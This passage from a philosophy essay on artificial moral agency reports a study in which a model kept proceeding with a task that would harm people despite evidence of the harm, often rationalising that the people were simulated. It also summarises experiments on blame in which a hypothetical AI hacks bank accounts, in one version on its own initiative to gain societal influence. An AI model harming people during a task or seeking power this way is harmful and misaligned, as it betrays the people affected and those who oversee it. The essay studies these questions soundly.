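The model may have had no moral knowledge and only produced suitable sentences, as Keshet might say. Or it may have had the relevant information but not used it while working on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues report that it often didn't reason about harm at all, and often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people were simulated. They suggest that its safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

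People also act against their own moral judgement. A driver may sincerely say that speeding kills and still speed on the way home. He is still a moral agent, and Semler similarly suggests that psychopaths may just be bad moral agents. But we would expect the driver to slow down at least sometimes if he saw children by the road. In the simulation, the additional evidence changed the model's answers, but the model was no less likely to go ahead.

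By Semler's standard, the model could identify a moral reason when asked, but the reason did not control its decision. An explicit instruction not to go ahead stopped it in most runs. In that situation, it responded much more to an order than to evidence that it would hurt someone. The model is like the autopilot with MedEthEx installed, whose moral assessments don't affect how it flies the plane.

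Järviniemi and colleagues found the same inconsistency, to a lesser extent, in other models. The result comes from one kind of situation, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5 never acts on moral reasons. But it does show that asking a system about right and wrong isn't enough to establish that it is an explicit moral agent. We also have to change the morally relevant facts and see whether the system acts differently, as with the two shop robots.

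### Replacing the question

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate about artificial moral agents is confused and of little practical use, partly because people mean different things by "moral agent". They would ask how far we should include machines in practices that normally involve moral agents, such as assigning responsibility, rather than whether machines qualify as moral agents. A hospital, for example, has to decide whether a computer system may approve prescriptions alone and who will be responsible for its mistakes. It can do this without settling whether the system has free will.

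They acknowledge that their approach raises a demarcation problem. A criterion strict enough to exclude every machine might also exclude some people who ought to be included, and loosening it to include them might let in some machines. When in doubt, they suggest, it is better to treat something as a moral agent when it isn't one than to exclude a real one.

This caution has a drawback, because a hospital that held its computer system responsible might be too easy on the staff who chose it. Whether the system is a moral agent also still matters to some extent. Before letting it approve prescriptions, the hospital would want to know whether evidence of danger to a patient changes its decisions, and this is a large part of what makes something an explicit moral agent.

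### How people assign causes and blame

How people assign responsibility when a machine is involved depends on what the machine decided. In a series of experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people from the UK and the US read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. They rated from 0 to 100 how far the AI and its user had each caused the losses, and how much each was to blame.

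In one of the experiments, about 160 people each read one of three versions of a scenario in which an AI hacks accounts for money. In the first, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts. In the second, the user only asks for money, and the AI decides to hack. In the third, the AI decides by itself to seek more influence in society and hacks the accounts to fund this.

| | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
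|---|---|---|---|---|
| User sets goal and means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User sets goal, AI chooses means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chooses goal and means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants saw the AI as more of a cause once it chose the means, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. The AI's autonomy may not explain all of the change between the first two versions. The user orders a crime in one and makes an innocent request in the other, which is a good reason to blame the user less regardless of the AI's autonomy.

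In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the accounts. On average, participants rated the human above 90 as a cause, compared with 79.5 for the AI that had made the same decision. People therefore seem to hold a human more responsible than a machine for the same act.

The ratings also depended on how many other possible causes the story mentioned. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's rating as a cause fell from 50.9 to 25.0, even though the user made the same innocent request in both versions. Adding a developer who had skipped the security tests also lowered the user's ratings, but had little effect on the AI's.

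These ratings therefore do not measure moral agency. An average blame score of more than 70 does not refute Misselhorn's claim that AI systems bear no responsibility. Some participants may have blamed the AI only in the way people blame the weather for a late train, and any who meant more than this could be wrong. The experiments are more useful for predicting what a jury might think, and they suggest that a user could look less guilty simply because a lawyer described the AI in more detail.

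### Agents and moral patients

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. Newborn babies and mice are moral patients, although neither can act for moral reasons. It is harder to say whether every moral agent is also a moral patient.

Philosophers have traditionally assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but Semler points out that an unconscious moral agent could be an exception. If only conscious beings can be moral patients, Semler's robot would have duties to us, such as keeping its promises, but we would have none to it, and switching it off wouldn't wrong it. Behdadi and Munthe note that some ethical theories make moral agency itself a criterion for moral consideration. On such a theory, the robot's ability to act for moral reasons could be enough for it to deserve moral consideration, even if it felt nothing.

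Being an agent in the way a chess program is one is a weaker reason for moral concern. The program has a goal, which it fails to reach when it loses a game. If this failure were enough to harm the program, anyone who beat it would owe it some consideration. The natural reply is that losing isn't bad for the program, because it feels nothing.

That reply is less convincing to anyone who thinks that people can be harmed without feeling it. Suppose a woman asks her family to burn her letters after her death, and they publish them instead. If this harms her even though she never finds out, then a being's interests can be harmed without it having a bad experience. Someone who accepts this has to explain why the program's goal doesn't give it interests too. They could say that the woman once cared about her letters, while the program has never cared about winning. But this explanation relies on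 caring, which a system can lack no matter how high it scores on autonomy and intelligence.

Behdadi and Munthe expect that sharing responsibility with machines will affect whether people see the machines as moral patients. A nurse who has worked beside a care robot for years might feel guilty after shouting at it. Her guilt would be understandable, but it wouldn't be evidence that the robot had interests she could harm.
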